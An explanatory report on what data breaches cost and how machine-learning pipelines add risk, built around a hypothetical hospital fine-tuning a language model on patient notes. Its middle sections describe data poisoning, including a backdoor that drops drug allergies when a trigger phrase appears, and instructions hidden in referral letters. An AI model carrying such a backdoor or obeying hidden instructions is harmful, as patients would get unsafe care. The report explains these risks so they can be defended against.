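# The Cost of Data Breaches and the Security Risks of Machine-Learning Pipelines

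## What is at stake in a data breach, and what does machine learning add?

A data breach occurs when someone sees, takes or exposes confidential information without authorisation. The information may be medical records, card numbers, passwords or trade secrets, and the cause may be a break-in, a dishonest employee or a mistake. Organisations that train or run machine-learning models, programs that derive their behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules, suffer the same breaches as other organisations. They also have more to protect, because an attacker can tamper with the examples, get a model to repeat them, or copy the model itself.

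### Breaches and other security incidents

A breach is one kind of security incident. The glossary entry *security incident* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers anything that actually or potentially endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information. Confidentiality means that only the right people can read the data, integrity means that nobody has improperly changed it, and availability means that people can access it when they need it.

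The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, from the telecoms company Verizon, counts an incident as a breach only if data is confirmed to have been disclosed to an unauthorised party. Flooding a website with traffic until it stops responding is an incident, but usually not a breach. The distinction affects the counts in some sectors much more than in others. In finance and insurance, 1,300 of the 3,809 incidents Verizon recorded were breaches, compared with 1,438 of 1,492 in healthcare.

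European law uses a wider definition, which covers the loss, destruction or alteration of personal data as well as its disclosure. *Personal data breaches* (2025), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, gives the example of a hospital hit by ransomware. This is software that encrypts files so that criminals can demand money for the key. Investigators confirm that no data left the network, and the hospital can restore its data from a backup within days. The hospital must still notify the regulator and the patients, because the outage led it to cancel or postpone surgery. Under Verizon's definition, the same event would be an incident but not a breach.

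A data breach can happen without a hacker. NIST's definition of a *Privacy Breach* includes authorised users who access data for an unauthorised purpose. The Department of Health and Human Services explains in its *Breach Notification Rule* that under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, regulators presume that an impermissible use or disclosure of patient information is a breach. Diaz (2026) reported in *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data* that a worker had put patient data into an AI tool that the hospital system had not approved. Johns Hopkins investigated, alerted the patients and offered credit monitoring.

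### Who bears the cost

The breached organisation pays to find out what happened, restore its systems, notify people and deal with lawyers and regulators, and it may lose business. Sometimes it also faces extortion. Zipp (2026), in *IRhythm discloses data stolen from third-party applications in cyberattack*, described an attacker who demanded payment from a cardiac monitoring company for not publishing its data. Estimates of the typical total cost run from under $100,000 to about $5 million, depending on whom they cover and which average they use.

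A breach also harms the people whose data leaked. The EDPB lists identity theft, fraud, financial loss, discrimination, damage to reputation and the loss of professional secrecy. A patient can replace a leaked card number but not a leaked medical history. Much of this harm never appears in the breached organisation's accounts, and so is missing from estimates of its costs.

Breaches also cost third parties money, including banks that reissue cards, insurers that settle claims, and business partners affected by another company's breach. Verizon found third-party involvement in 48% of all breaches and 32% of those in healthcare. A breach at one software supplier can force each of its customers to notify patients and check systems.

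### A hospital's machine-learning pipeline

Suppose a hospital wants a program to draft discharge letters. It takes a language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment, and fine-tunes it on the hospital's own patient notes. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a smaller, specialised collection of text. Similar projects already exist. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a Japanese university hospital that runs language models on its own premises. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned models to diagnose disease using 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System.

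A machine-learning pipeline is the series of steps from collecting data to training, storing and deploying a model, together with the software and suppliers those steps rely on. Different people have access to different parts of it.

Data collection starts before the hospital is involved, when a supplier trains the base model on text from the web. Anyone who publishes web pages can therefore affect the model without any contact with the hospital. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) describes one way this can happen. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains on the list and replace their content.

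A different set of people has access to the hospital's own notes. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) lists radiology technicians, pathology staff, records personnel, data analysts and research coordinators, who can all add or change data as part of their jobs. The paper's attack scenarios are hypothetical, but these staff routinely have such access. Suppliers may also handle the raw data. *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, 2026) reports a lawsuit alleging that Dayton Children's Hospital let the maker of its transcription software take recordings of patients offsite and use them to improve the maker's products.

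Staff or contractors then clean the data. They remove duplicates, replace names with codes and label the notes. This work tends to produce extra copies outside the main records system, which an intruder or a careless employee can expose. The list that links codes to names is also a target, since anyone who has it can identify the patients again. A contractor can also assign wrong labels. Errors at this stage carry over into the model. *AI Data Security* (2025), from the US National Security Agency and its partner agencies, warns that anyone able to tamper with training data can change how a model makes decisions, because training is where the model picks up its rules for deciding.

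During training, software feeds the model batches of notes and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine what it produces. An employee or an outside programmer who maintains one of the software libraries could change the training code. The base model could also already contain harmful behaviour, and NIST cites research in which such behaviour survived later fine-tuning. The same danger applies to adapters, small files of additional weights that developers download and combine with a base model. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* (Aroua, Kammoun and colleagues, 2026) warns that the public sites where people share adapters still lack strong checks on where the files came from.

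The hospital then stores the finished weights as a file. Anyone who has the file and knows the model's design can run the model on their own computers, where the hospital's access controls don't apply. An intruder, a system administrator or an employee of the cloud provider might copy the file. Someone with permission to write to the same storage could replace it with an altered version.

Once the model is deployed, the hospital may sell the service to other clinics, whose software sends queries and receives answers through an API (the interface between a customer's programs and the model). A customer can choose thousands of queries and study the answers without breaking into anything. People who are not users may also have some influence over the model. If it processes referral letters, the author of a letter can hide instructions in the text, because a language model receives instructions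 and data through the same channel.

Finally, the system's logs can be as sensitive as the notes it was trained on, because they record the symptoms, names and test results that clinicians type in. An intruder could steal them like any other database. Aroua and colleagues describe a related failure in which poor separation between sessions shows one patient's information to someone working on another case. Logs can also become training data. If the hospital uses clinicians' corrections to improve the next version, everyone who writes a correction slightly influences what the model learns.

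### Kinds of access

Job titles are a poor guide to what an attacker can do, since an employee may have no more access to a model than a customer has. NIST instead classifies attackers by what they can control or query. Applied to the hospital, its main categories look like this:

| Kind of access | Who might have it | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Control of training data | Web publisher, records clerk, labelling contractor | Adding or changing examples |
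| Control of source code | Engineer, maintainer of a software library | Changing how training works |
| Control of the model | Supplier of the base model, intruder with write access | Changing or replacing the weights |
| Query access | Clinician, paying customer | Sending chosen inputs and studying the outputs |
| Control of material used at run time | Author of a referral letter | Hiding instructions in text the model processes |

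An attacker's knowledge of the system matters as well as their control over it. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and relies on queries, while in a white-box attack they know the whole system, including its design and weights. An intruder who can read the weights but not change them still gains a great deal, because that knowledge makes other attacks stronger.

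### What machine learning adds

Many of the hospital's risks are familiar ones, such as the theft of notes or logs, which is a data breach with or without a model. Machine learning adds three kinds of risk: poisoned data, leaked training data, and copied or stolen models.

Data poisoning means placing harmful examples in a model's training data to change its behaviour. The change may be general, such as worse letters for everyone, or it may be a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. A backdoored model at the hospital might normally write sound letters but leave out the patient's drug allergies when a note contains a particular phrase. Tests without that phrase would not reveal the backdoor. The attacker doesn't have to take any data, so poisoning can happen without a data breach.

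Training data can leak because of memorisation, the storing of particular training examples in a model's weights. Li and colleagues, for instance, found that their fine-tuned models reproduced identifying details from patient records. Attackers exploit a model's traces of its training data in several ways:

- Training-data extraction is getting a model to output examples it memorised, such as a passage from a patient's note.
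- Membership inference is working out from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training data. If the hospital had trained only on notes from an HIV clinic, a correct answer would disclose a diagnosis without revealing a word of the note.
- Model inversion is reconstructing features of the training data from a model's outputs, including the confidence it assigns to different answers.

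The model is also worth stealing. An intruder may copy the weights directly, and a customer may attempt model extraction, which is recovering a model's parameters or abilities by querying it. Developers commonly use distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another, to make smaller and cheaper models, but a competitor can use it without permission. If its model were copied, the hospital would lose some of the advantage it had paid for. It might also lose patient data, since a copy of the weights contains whatever the original memorised.

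### Why changing the password is not a repair

The hospital can cancel a stolen password or restore a corrupted database entry from a backup. Both repairs work because the damage is in a specific place. What a model has learned is not stored in any one place because of how training works.

In the simplest version of training, each step changes the weights by the rule

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

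The gradient is a list with one number for every weight, showing how a small change in that weight would affect the model's error on the current batch of examples. One patient's note can therefore shift a very large number of weights by tiny amounts. Every later gradient depends on the updated weights, and so on the effect of that note. After training, the model has no separate record of the patient to delete, and subtracting the original shift would not undo its effect on later updates.

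Deleting the note from the hospital's records therefore does not change the model. Further training does not reliably remove the note's influence either. Li and colleagues found that much of what models had memorised in one round of training survived the next. NIST distinguishes two ways to remove the influence of particular records. Engineers can retrain without them, either from scratch or from a version saved before the model was trained on them, or they can adjust the existing weights to approximate that result. Retraining takes more computation but gives stronger guarantees. It also requires knowing which records to leave out, and these are hard to identify after a poisoning attack. If the fault is in the base model, the hospital cannot correct it by retraining on its own notes and must turn to the supplier or choose another model.

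The hospital can also take the cruder step of withdrawing the model. That stops further harm from a poisoned model and further leaks through the hospital's own API, but a thief can keep using stolen weights offline for as long as the model is useful. Changing passwords still helps, because it may keep the same intruder from coming back.

### AI-enabled breaches, attacks on AI systems, and breaches at AI companies

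News reports often use "AI breach" for different events. *AI is on both sides of the firewall* (Lewis, 2026) points to two of them in hospitals, where AI is both a source of data risks and a factor in intrusions. It helps to ask separately what tool the attacker used, what the attacker wanted, and what business the victim is in.

An AI-enabled breach is one in which the attacker used AI, whatever the target. For example, a criminal might use AI to imitate the voice of a hospital's head of IT, persuade the help desk to reset a password, and take billing records. This could happen even if the hospital had no AI models of its own. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), which summarises a survey of 602 breached organisations, reports that most AI-enabled attacks involved faked identities of this kind or malicious software made with AI.

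An attack on an AI system targets a model, its data or the software around it, and the attacker may use no AI at all. The term's scope varies by source. IBM reports breaches "targeting AI models or applications" and lists badly configured cloud services among the common causes. NIST's taxonomy covers only attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, and leaves the rest to conventional cybersecurity. A thief who downloads the hospital's model weights from an unprotected storage folder would fit IBM's description but not NIST's.

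A breach at an AI company is ordinary when the company's line of business is incidental to it. If someone uses a stolen password to take the customer list of the company that supplies the hospital's base model, the consequences are much the same as at any other software company. The breach is little evidence about the safety of the supplier's models unless the intruder also reached the weights or the training data.

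Some events fit none of these descriptions. At Johns Hopkins, the data went into an AI tool, but there was no attacker. Other events fit more than one. For example, a criminal who uses AI-written malware to steal a model's weights has committed an AI-enabled breach and attacked an AI system. IBM found that one in four malicious breaches were AI-enabled and that more than 20% of organisations had reported a breach targeting AI models or applications. The two figures can't be added together because the categories overlap, and because one is a share of breaches and the other a share of organisations.

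## How is the cost of a data breach estimated?

No public register lists what data breaches cost, and most organisations never publish a figure. Researchers estimate the cost mainly by interviewing breached organisations, collecting losses from public records, analysing insurance claims, or measuring how far a company's share price falls after it announces a breach.

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) gives a global mean cost of $4.99 million per breach, about 60 times the median of $83,000 in Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026). A few very large losses can pull a mean far above the median, which is the cost that half of incidents exceed, so the two figures would differ even if they described the same incidents. The studies also cover different organisations and count different costs.

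### Interviews with breached organisations

The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducts the interviews for IBM's study, and IBM sponsors the work and analyses the results. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. The average cost was a record, 12% higher than the year before. IBM attributes the rise to higher costs for detection, escalation and lost business.

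For IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), researchers held 3,470 interviews at 600 organisations with people who knew about the breach and what it had cost, such as executives, finance heads and security staff. For each type of cost, interviewees marked a position on a number line instead of stating an exact amount. This kept the details confidential and made organisations more willing to answer.

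The researchers use activity-based costing, which means that they list the work a breach causes and assign a cost to each activity according to the resources it used. The activities fall into four categories:

- Detection and escalation covers forensic investigation, audits, crisis management and reports to executives and boards.
- Notification covers letters, emails and calls to the people affected, as well as dealings with regulators and outside experts.
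- Post-breach response covers help desks, credit monitoring, replacement cards and accounts, legal costs, product discounts and fines.
- Lost business covers revenue lost while systems are down, customers who leave, the cost of attracting new ones, and damage to reputation.

An organization has invoices for some of these costs and must estimate the others. If the hospital in the previous section had a breach, it would know what it paid a forensic firm. It would have a rougher idea of the hours its own staff spent, and would have to guess how many patients went elsewhere because of the breach. IBM's researchers extrapolate the value of lost customers from changes in how many leave and join.

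The headline average leaves out very small and very large breaches. The breaches in the 2025 study each exposed between 2,960 and 113,620 records. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2024* (2024) covered "mega breaches" separately. The list of activities also leaves out ransoms and stolen funds, which made up about a quarter of the known losses in Verizon's insurance data.

IBM acknowledges other limits. The sample is not random, so nobody can calculate a margin of error for the average. The organisations also change every year. Ponemon tries to match them by industry, size and location, but some of the 12% rise could come from differences in who took part. The researchers did not test whether organisations that declined to participate had different costs, and they believe their sample leans towards those with more mature security programmes. Such organisations might contain a breach more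 cheaply, but they might also record its costs more fully.

IBM also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells security software and consulting. The 2026 report's web page promotes those products below the headline figures. The figures may still be accurate, but outsiders cannot check them properly because the benchmark method is proprietary and the organisations are anonymous.

Interviews are still useful because they can capture staff time and lost customers, which rarely appear in court filings or insurance claims. Asking several people at each organisation is better than relying on one person's impression, and Ponemon has studied 6,485 organisations since 2005. Other researchers use such surveys because better data are scarce. *RCVaR* (Franco, Künzler and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that estimates a company's likely losses from industry reports, as an alternative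 to models that depend on experts' guesses about the probability of an attack. The paper shows that survey figures can be useful for planning, but it doesn't establish that they are accurate.

### Public loss records

Some costs become public through breach notices, company filings, lawsuits and freedom-of-information requests. Zywave collects them in a database used by insurers and formerly owned by Advisen. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency sponsored, draws on more than 150,000 incidents from this database. Among those from 2015 to 2024 with a known loss, the median loss was $603,000 and the mean was $14 million, in 2024 dollars. The most expensive 5% cost more than $32 million each.

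Most incidents in the database have no recorded loss figure. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues, 2022) found a non-zero figure for only 4,667 of 132,126 events, or 3.5%, in an earlier version of the database. The recorded figures tend to cover direct costs, such as incident response, lost revenue and legal settlements. They often omit damage to reputation and other indirect costs, so they are too low for many incidents.

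Selection can push the estimate in the opposite direction, because a large loss is more likely to become public than a small one. The Cyentia Institute showed this with a second set of 2024 incidents, which the company Feedly had gathered largely from news coverage. The median loss in that set was $28.5 million, about 30 times the $950,000 median for 2024 incidents in the main database. The main database was built for insurers and includes many minor breaches that journalists tend not to report.

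RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016) reported on an earlier study of the Advisen data, in which Sasha Romanosky examined about 12,000 incidents and found a typical cost of about $200,000. This challenged the idea that a typical breach costs millions. Most incidents cost the company less than 0.4% of its annual revenue. Romanosky argued that costs this small gave companies little reason to spend more on security, since they could lose far more to fraud and bad debt.

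Median losses calculated from the database differ considerably depending on which years and events researchers include. Shevchenko and colleagues found a median of only $108,000 for 2008 to 2020. About 41% of the losses in their sample came from a category that covers contacting people, or publicising information about them, without permission. These events had a median cost of $30,000, compared with $500,000 for malicious data breaches.

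How much the cost has risen over time is also uncertain, though the rise itself is more credible. A trend analysis by the Cyentia Institute shows the median cost increasing fifteenfold, from $190,000 in 2008 to $2.9 million in 2024. But that 2024 figure is about three times the $950,000 median the institute reports elsewhere for incidents that year.

### Insurance claims

Insurers need to know what an incident cost, or at least the part their policy covers. For its Breach Impact Study, Verizon worked with CyberAcuView, an organisation founded by major cyber insurers, to examine 69,683 US claims for incidents between January 2019 and October 2025. Of these, 38,181 had recorded losses. The published distribution, based on 24,873 claims, has a median loss of about $83,000. The top 10% of losses exceeded $920,000, and the top 2.5% exceeded $5 million.

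For each loss, the researchers estimated the insurable loss, which is the part that the policy covers. They added the deductible, which the policyholder pays before the insurance begins, to the amount the insurer had paid, or had set aside if the claim was still open.

Suppose the hospital has a policy with a $50,000 deductible and a $1 million limit. It suffers a breach that causes $400,000 of covered costs and $200,000 of losses that the policy excludes. The insurer pays $350,000. The recorded loss, which is the payout plus the deductible, is $400,000, although the hospital's breach cost $600,000 in total. If the covered costs had been $3 million, the insurer would have paid its $1 million limit and the recorded loss would have been only $1.05 million.

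Verizon describes its figures as a floor because they omit uninsured losses and reputational damage. Policies can also cap particular types of cost below the overall limit, which can hide part of the covered loss. Large organisations often stack several policies, and the data may not include all of them. Only about 0.7% of claims reached the overall policy limit, so the limit has little effect on the median. It matters more for the largest losses, which strongly influence the mean.

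The typical incident may still cost less than Verizon's median, because Verizon left out claims where the insurer neither paid anything nor set money aside. The losses in those cases were smaller than the deductible, but the researchers did not know by how much. The hospital's breach would have been left out if it had cost $30,000. Including these claims at their true cost would probably lower the median, even though many of the recorded losses are underestimates.

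The claims also cover more than data breaches. They include ransomware, payments diverted by fraudsters, and outages caused by faulty software, and some of these incidents expose no confidential information. They leave out organisations that had no insurance or did not make a claim.

Verizon withholds the mean loss, saying only that it has seven figures. It explains that it does not want language models to pick up the number and spread it on social media. Its more substantive reason is that a few extreme losses can distort a mean, while a median better represents the typical case. A median suits an organisation that wants to know what usually happens, but an insurer that has to pay for every incident also needs the mean.

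### Share prices

For a company listed on a stock exchange, researchers can look at how investors react to a breach. This is called an event study. They use the company's past returns to estimate how its shares normally move with the market, and subtract the return they would have expected from the one that occurred:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Researchers add up the abnormal returns over a few days around the announcement and multiply the total by the company's market value. If a company worth $10 billion falls by 1.5% when the market's movement implied a fall of 0.5%, the abnormal return is −1%, or a loss of $100 million for shareholders.

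This method is useful because the share price reflects what investors expect the breach to cost, including lost customers and lawsuits that might take years to settle. But investors can be wrong, other news may arrive on the same day, and share prices often move by 1% without any breach. Averaging across many companies reduces this noise but reveals little about any single breach. The method can't be used for hospitals, public agencies or private companies without traded shares, and it leaves out harm to the people whose data leaked unless investors expect the company to pay for it.

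### Why the estimates differ by a factor of 60

The figures are easier to compare side by side:

| Source | Losses examined | Median | Mean | Largest losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Interviews at 602 organisations | — | $4.99 million | Very large breaches excluded |
| Cyentia Institute | Public records, 2015–2024 | $603,000 | $14 million | 5% above $32 million |
| Shevchenko and colleagues | Public records, 2008–2020 | $108,000 | $16.8 million | 5% above $20.2 million |
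| Verizon | US insurance claims, 2019–2025 | $83,000 | Seven figures | 2.5% above $5 million |

Most of the 60-fold gap between IBM's and Verizon's figures comes from comparing IBM's mean with Verizon's median. Verizon's own mean is seven figures, or at least $1 million, which is at least 12 times its median. IBM's mean is therefore at most five times Verizon's.

Much of the remaining difference probably comes from which incidents each source includes. Every breach in IBM's 2025 sample exposed at least 2,960 records, whereas an insurance claim may concern a single diverted payment. Organisation size also matters. In Verizon's data, the median loss at large companies was more than seven times that at small ones. IBM also counts lost customers and damaged reputation, which Verizon's figures mostly leave out.

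The public records have higher means than IBM's survey, even though their medians are far below $4.99 million. The records have no upper limit on breach size, and their sources are more likely to include very large losses. If IBM had included the largest breaches, its average would probably have been higher too.

### How much the largest losses matter

Breach costs are heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, very large losses make up much of the total. In the data of Shevchenko and colleagues, the most expensive 0.5% of events (roughly 23 of 4,667) cost about as much as all the others combined. Removing them would cut the mean by about half and leave the median almost unchanged.

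Verizon's percentiles make it possible to test how heavy the tail is. A common starting point is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the losses follow a bell curve. This already allows for some very large losses. Its spread depends on a single number, sigma, which can be worked out from the median and the threshold for the top 10%. In a bell curve, 10% of values lie more than 1.28 standard deviations above the middle, so

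sigma = ln(920,000 ÷ 83,000) ÷ 1.28 ≈ 1.88

The top 2.5% begins 1.96 standard deviations above the middle. The lognormal curve therefore predicts a threshold of

83,000 × e^(1.96 × 1.88) ≈ $3.3 million

The mean of a lognormal distribution is the median multiplied by e^(sigma² ÷ 2), which gives

83,000 × e^(1.88² ÷ 2) ≈ $0.5 million

Verizon reports a threshold above $5 million and a mean of at least $1 million, so the real tail is heavier than the curve predicts.

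A larger sigma does not solve the problem. A sigma of about 2.09 would put the threshold for the top 2.5% of losses at $5 million, but the mean would still be only about $740,000. The threshold for the top 10% would rise to about $1.2 million, well above the actual figure. Much of the mean must come from losses above the top 2.5% threshold, and policy limits have already reduced some of those losses.

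The same calculation works better for the Cyentia Institute's data. A lognormal curve through its median and 95th percentile has a mean of about $11 million, compared with the reported $14 million. The lognormal approximates some sets of losses reasonably well, but a reserve based on it could still be too small for the worst cases.

### Why a flat cost per record fails

One way to estimate the cost of a breach is to multiply the number of records exposed by the average cost per record in past breaches. IBM warns against using its own per-record average for breaches of millions of records, because none of the breaches in its sample was nearly that large.

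Many costs of a breach do not grow in proportion to the number of records, so the cost per record in a small breach is a poor guide to the cost of a large one. An organisation needs investigators and lawyers whether it loses ten thousand records or ten million. Suppose, for illustration, that a breach costs $1 million plus $10 per record. A breach of 10,000 records would then cost $1.1 million, or $110 per record. Multiplying $110 by 10 million records gives $1.1 billion, but a breach of that size would actually cost $101 million.

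Records also differ in value, and a breach can be expensive for reasons unrelated to how many records it affects. For example, ransomware that exposes only a few files may force a hospital to cancel operations. Shevchenko and colleagues found no clear overall relationship between the number of records affected and the size of the loss, although the two were correlated in some business sectors.

Other research has found a relationship on logarithmic scales. Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, cite work in which the logarithm of the loss rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of records. This is equivalent to

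loss = a × records^b

where a and b are constants estimated from the data. A flat cost per record would require b to equal exactly 1. If b were 0.5, a breach with 100 times as many records would cost only ten times as much. Even a good fit of this kind describes the average pattern, and individual breaches may fall far from the line. The number of records may help to predict a loss when combined with other information, but it is a poor substitute for an estimate of the actual costs.

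### When the average may not exist

Some researchers have found tails so heavy that the distribution has no finite mean. They describe the largest losses with a power law, in which the probability of a loss greater than x falls in proportion to

x^(−τ)

The exponent τ (tau) measures how quickly large losses become rarer. The mean loss is finite only if τ is greater than 1. If τ is 1.5, losses ten times as large are about 32 times as rare, so the very largest add relatively little to the mean. If τ is 0.7, losses ten times as large are only about five times as rare. Each tenfold increase in size then adds about twice as much to the mean as the one before, so the mean is infinite.

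Malavasi and colleagues estimated the exponent from 3,792 losses in the Advisen database, using a standard method that compares the largest losses with a chosen threshold. Their estimates were typically below 0.5 across incident types and business sectors, and they concluded that cyber losses generally have infinite means. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites studies by Eling and Wirfs and by Eling and Schnell that put the exponent between 0.6 and 0.7. Maillart and Sornette (2008) had earlier found an exponent of about 0.7 in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, but for the number of personal identities lost in each event rather than the financial loss.

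Insurance claims provide more recent evidence, although it too isn't measured in money. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used a language model to find more than 150 events between 2020 and 2024 that affected several policyholders at once. Events with ten times as many victims were only about 5.5 times as rare, which corresponds to a τ of 0.74. But a lognormal distribution, which always has a finite mean, fitted the data at least as well, and the sample was too small to show which distribution was right.

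Projections from such a curve are very uncertain. Henderson and colleagues estimated that an event 100 times larger than the biggest in their data would occur about once every 206 years. When they repeated the calculation on resampled data, the estimates had a standard deviation of 621 years. They put the loss from such an event at about $200 billion, which they considered manageable for the global insurance industry.

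The fitted curve has an infinite mean, but a real breach can only cost as much as there is money to lose. The curve must therefore stop being accurate above some size of loss. Nobody knows what that size is, and until losses reach it, the average behaves as if there were no limit. With an exponent of 0.7, collecting ten times as many losses would typically raise their average by a factor of about 2.7, even if breaches had not become more expensive. A single new catastrophe could also change the average substantially.

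IBM has a reasonable argument for excluding the largest breaches. Its average would be much less stable if one exceptional case could dominate it, and most organisations will never experience a breach of that size. However, the exclusion means that the $4.99 million figure applies only to breaches within the chosen range. Multiplying it by the number of breaches in a country would not give the national cost, because the calculation would leave out the largest breaches and assign millions of dollars to each of many small ones.

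## What makes a breach more or less expensive?

The average cost of a breach is a poor guide for any one organisation, because costs depend heavily on who suffers the breach and what it disrupts. The evidence is strongest for the effect of an organisation's size, on which three separate datasets agree. It is much weaker for IBM's claim that AI security tools save nearly $2 million per breach.

### Size of the organisation

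In Verizon's insurance claims data, the median loss was about $38,000 for companies with annual revenue below $25 million, $96,000 for those between $25 million and $250 million, and $283,000 for larger ones. The gap was wider among the top 2.5% of losses, which began at about $1 million for the smallest companies and at more than $22 million for the largest.

Public loss records follow the same pattern. The Cyentia Institute found a median loss of $357,000 for companies with revenue below $100 million and $2.2 million for those above $10 billion.

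NetDiligence collects claims data from insurers. Its *Cyber Claims Study 2025 Report* (2025) covers 10,402 incidents between 2020 and 2024 and sets the boundary between small and large companies at $2 billion in revenue. Large companies made only 2% of the claims but accounted for 51% of the total cost. According to the accompanying slides, *Annual Cyber Claims Study 2025 Report*, 24% of large companies' claims reached $5 million, compared with 0.7% of smaller companies'.

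Breaches tend to cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. In Verizon's data, the worst 2.5% of losses cost the smallest companies more than 7% of a year's revenue, but cost medium-sized and large companies no more than 2%. In NetDiligence's data, the average large company had 116 times the revenue of the average smaller one, but its average incident cost only 39 times as much ($10.3 million against $264,000). Fixed costs, such as investigators and lawyers, probably explain part of this.

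A company with modest revenue can still suffer a very large loss. Of the eight claims above $100 million in NetDiligence's data, two came from companies with revenue below $700 million. Both were ransomware attacks that stopped the business, and in each case the interruption alone cost more than $90 million.

### What the money goes on

Business interruption, the income lost while systems are down, is less common than response and recovery but seems to cost about five times as much on average when it occurs. It appears in about 10% of Verizon's claims but makes up 22% of losses. Response and recovery, which includes forensic investigation and restoring data, appears in almost 70% of claims and makes up 29% of losses. The estimate of five times comes from dividing each category's share of losses by its share of claims.

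Business interruption grew from 21% of losses in 2023 to 32% in 2024. Some of that growth may reflect a change in record-keeping. In 2024 the dataset added a separate category for interruptions caused by a supplier's outage. These made up 13% of losses that year, while the original category stayed about the same. But software providers also had several widespread outages in 2024, so the increase may be real.

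Legal liability appears in only 6.4% of claims. The median legal liability loss is about $22,000, but the top 2.5% of these losses exceed $4.1 million. Their share of all losses fell from 11% in 2023 to 4% in 2024. The drop probably reflects how long claims with lawsuits take to close, rather than cheaper lawsuits, because Verizon uses only closed claims to break losses down by type.

Suppose the hospital had a breach in late 2024. It might pay its forensic firm within weeks, but a lawsuit by its patients could take three years to settle. The insurance claim would stay open until then, and Verizon's breakdown excludes open claims. The 2024 claims that have already closed are therefore disproportionately ones in which nobody sued, and even these can reopen if someone sues later.

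Other evidence suggests that litigation is becoming more expensive. The *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) from Chubb, a large insurer, attributes larger claims partly to business interruption and the rising cost of lawsuits over breaches and privacy. Hospitals are particularly exposed, since liability accounts for 23% of known losses in Verizon's healthcare claims.

### Supply-chain incidents

A software supply-chain incident starts in a product that many organisations use. An attacker may hide malware in it, or the supplier may release a faulty update that causes outages. These incidents make up only 2% of Verizon's claims, but their median loss was $252,666, about three times the overall median. The top 2.5% exceeded $100 million. That threshold is imprecise because 2.5% of the 600 claims is only 15, and it may be too low because some of the largest losses reached their policy limits.

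Verizon separately counts incidents in which an attacker compromises a hosting or service provider and harms its customers. The median loss in these incidents was about $141,000, and the top 2.5% of losses exceeded $12 million. Business interruption made up half of the losses across both groups. Customers often cannot fix a supplier's outage themselves and have to wait.

These figures partly measure how much companies depend on their suppliers rather than what leaked data costs, because a faulty update can close a business for days without exposing any records.

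### Type of incident

Ransomware costs far more than most fraud. Among smaller companies in NetDiligence's data, the average ransomware incident cost $631,000, compared with $98,000 for business email compromise. In the latter, a criminal typically poses as a supplier and persuades the victim to pay an invoice into the wrong account, so the invoice limits how much the criminal can steal at once. A ransomware gang can set its demand according to the victim's revenue, and the victim may also lose income. However, 48% of ransomware claims in Verizon's data included neither a ransom nor the cost of restoring data, perhaps because the attack failed or the criminals only threatened to publish what they had taken.

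The Cyentia Institute's inflation-adjusted trend analysis found that since 2008 the median ransomware loss has risen from $155,500 to $3.2 million in 2024, while the median loss from accidental disclosures and insider misuse has fallen from $150,200 to $6,900. The institute suggests that disclosure laws brought many minor accidents into the public record, which could have lowered the median even if the typical accident did not become cheaper.

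### Sector

The sources disagree about which sectors have the most expensive breaches. The Cyentia Institute's figures below cover public records, while the last column comes from IBM's 2025 survey:

| Sector | Cyentia median | Cyentia top 5% begins at | IBM mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | $1 million | $194 million | $5.56 million |
| Retail | $746,000 | $45 million | $3.54 million |
| Healthcare | $557,000 | $14 million | $7.42 million |
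| Education | $249,000 | $6 million | $3.80 million |
| Public sector | $214,000 | $18 million | $2.86 million |

Healthcare has the highest mean cost in IBM's survey but a below-average median in the public records. Health privacy law may explain some of the difference, because it makes hospitals report many small disclosures that pull the median down. IBM's survey leaves these out. Healthcare still ranked first in the 2026 survey, at $6.64 million, although Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) notes that finance had almost caught up, at $6.29 million.

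A sector's average can also depend on one or two cases. In NetDiligence's data, 184 ransomware claims from smaller healthcare companies had an average cost of $1.4 million. One of the attacks that cost more than $100 million was on a healthcare company, and it alone would account for more than a third of that average.

Sectors differ more clearly in the types of losses they suffer. In Verizon's claims data, the median interruption loss for manufacturers was $232,000, more than twice the median for all sectors, presumably because a factory can't make goods to sell while it is shut down. In education, response and recovery made up 54% of known losses.

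### Country and regulation

In IBM's 2026 survey, a breach in the United States cost a mean of $11.5 million, about 2.3 times the global mean and 13% more than the year before. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) attributes the increase to higher regulatory fines and business costs, and Baker Donelson adds the risk of litigation. Discussing the previous year's figure, an IBM analyst quoted by SecurityWeek also mentioned higher labour costs, which make investigations more expensive.

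These explanations are plausible, but the survey does not separate them from other differences between countries. For example, American participants might be larger companies. The role of fines is especially uncertain. Fewer than 50 of Verizon's claims, all of them from the United States, involved regulatory penalties or payment-card fines, though insurance does not cover every fine.

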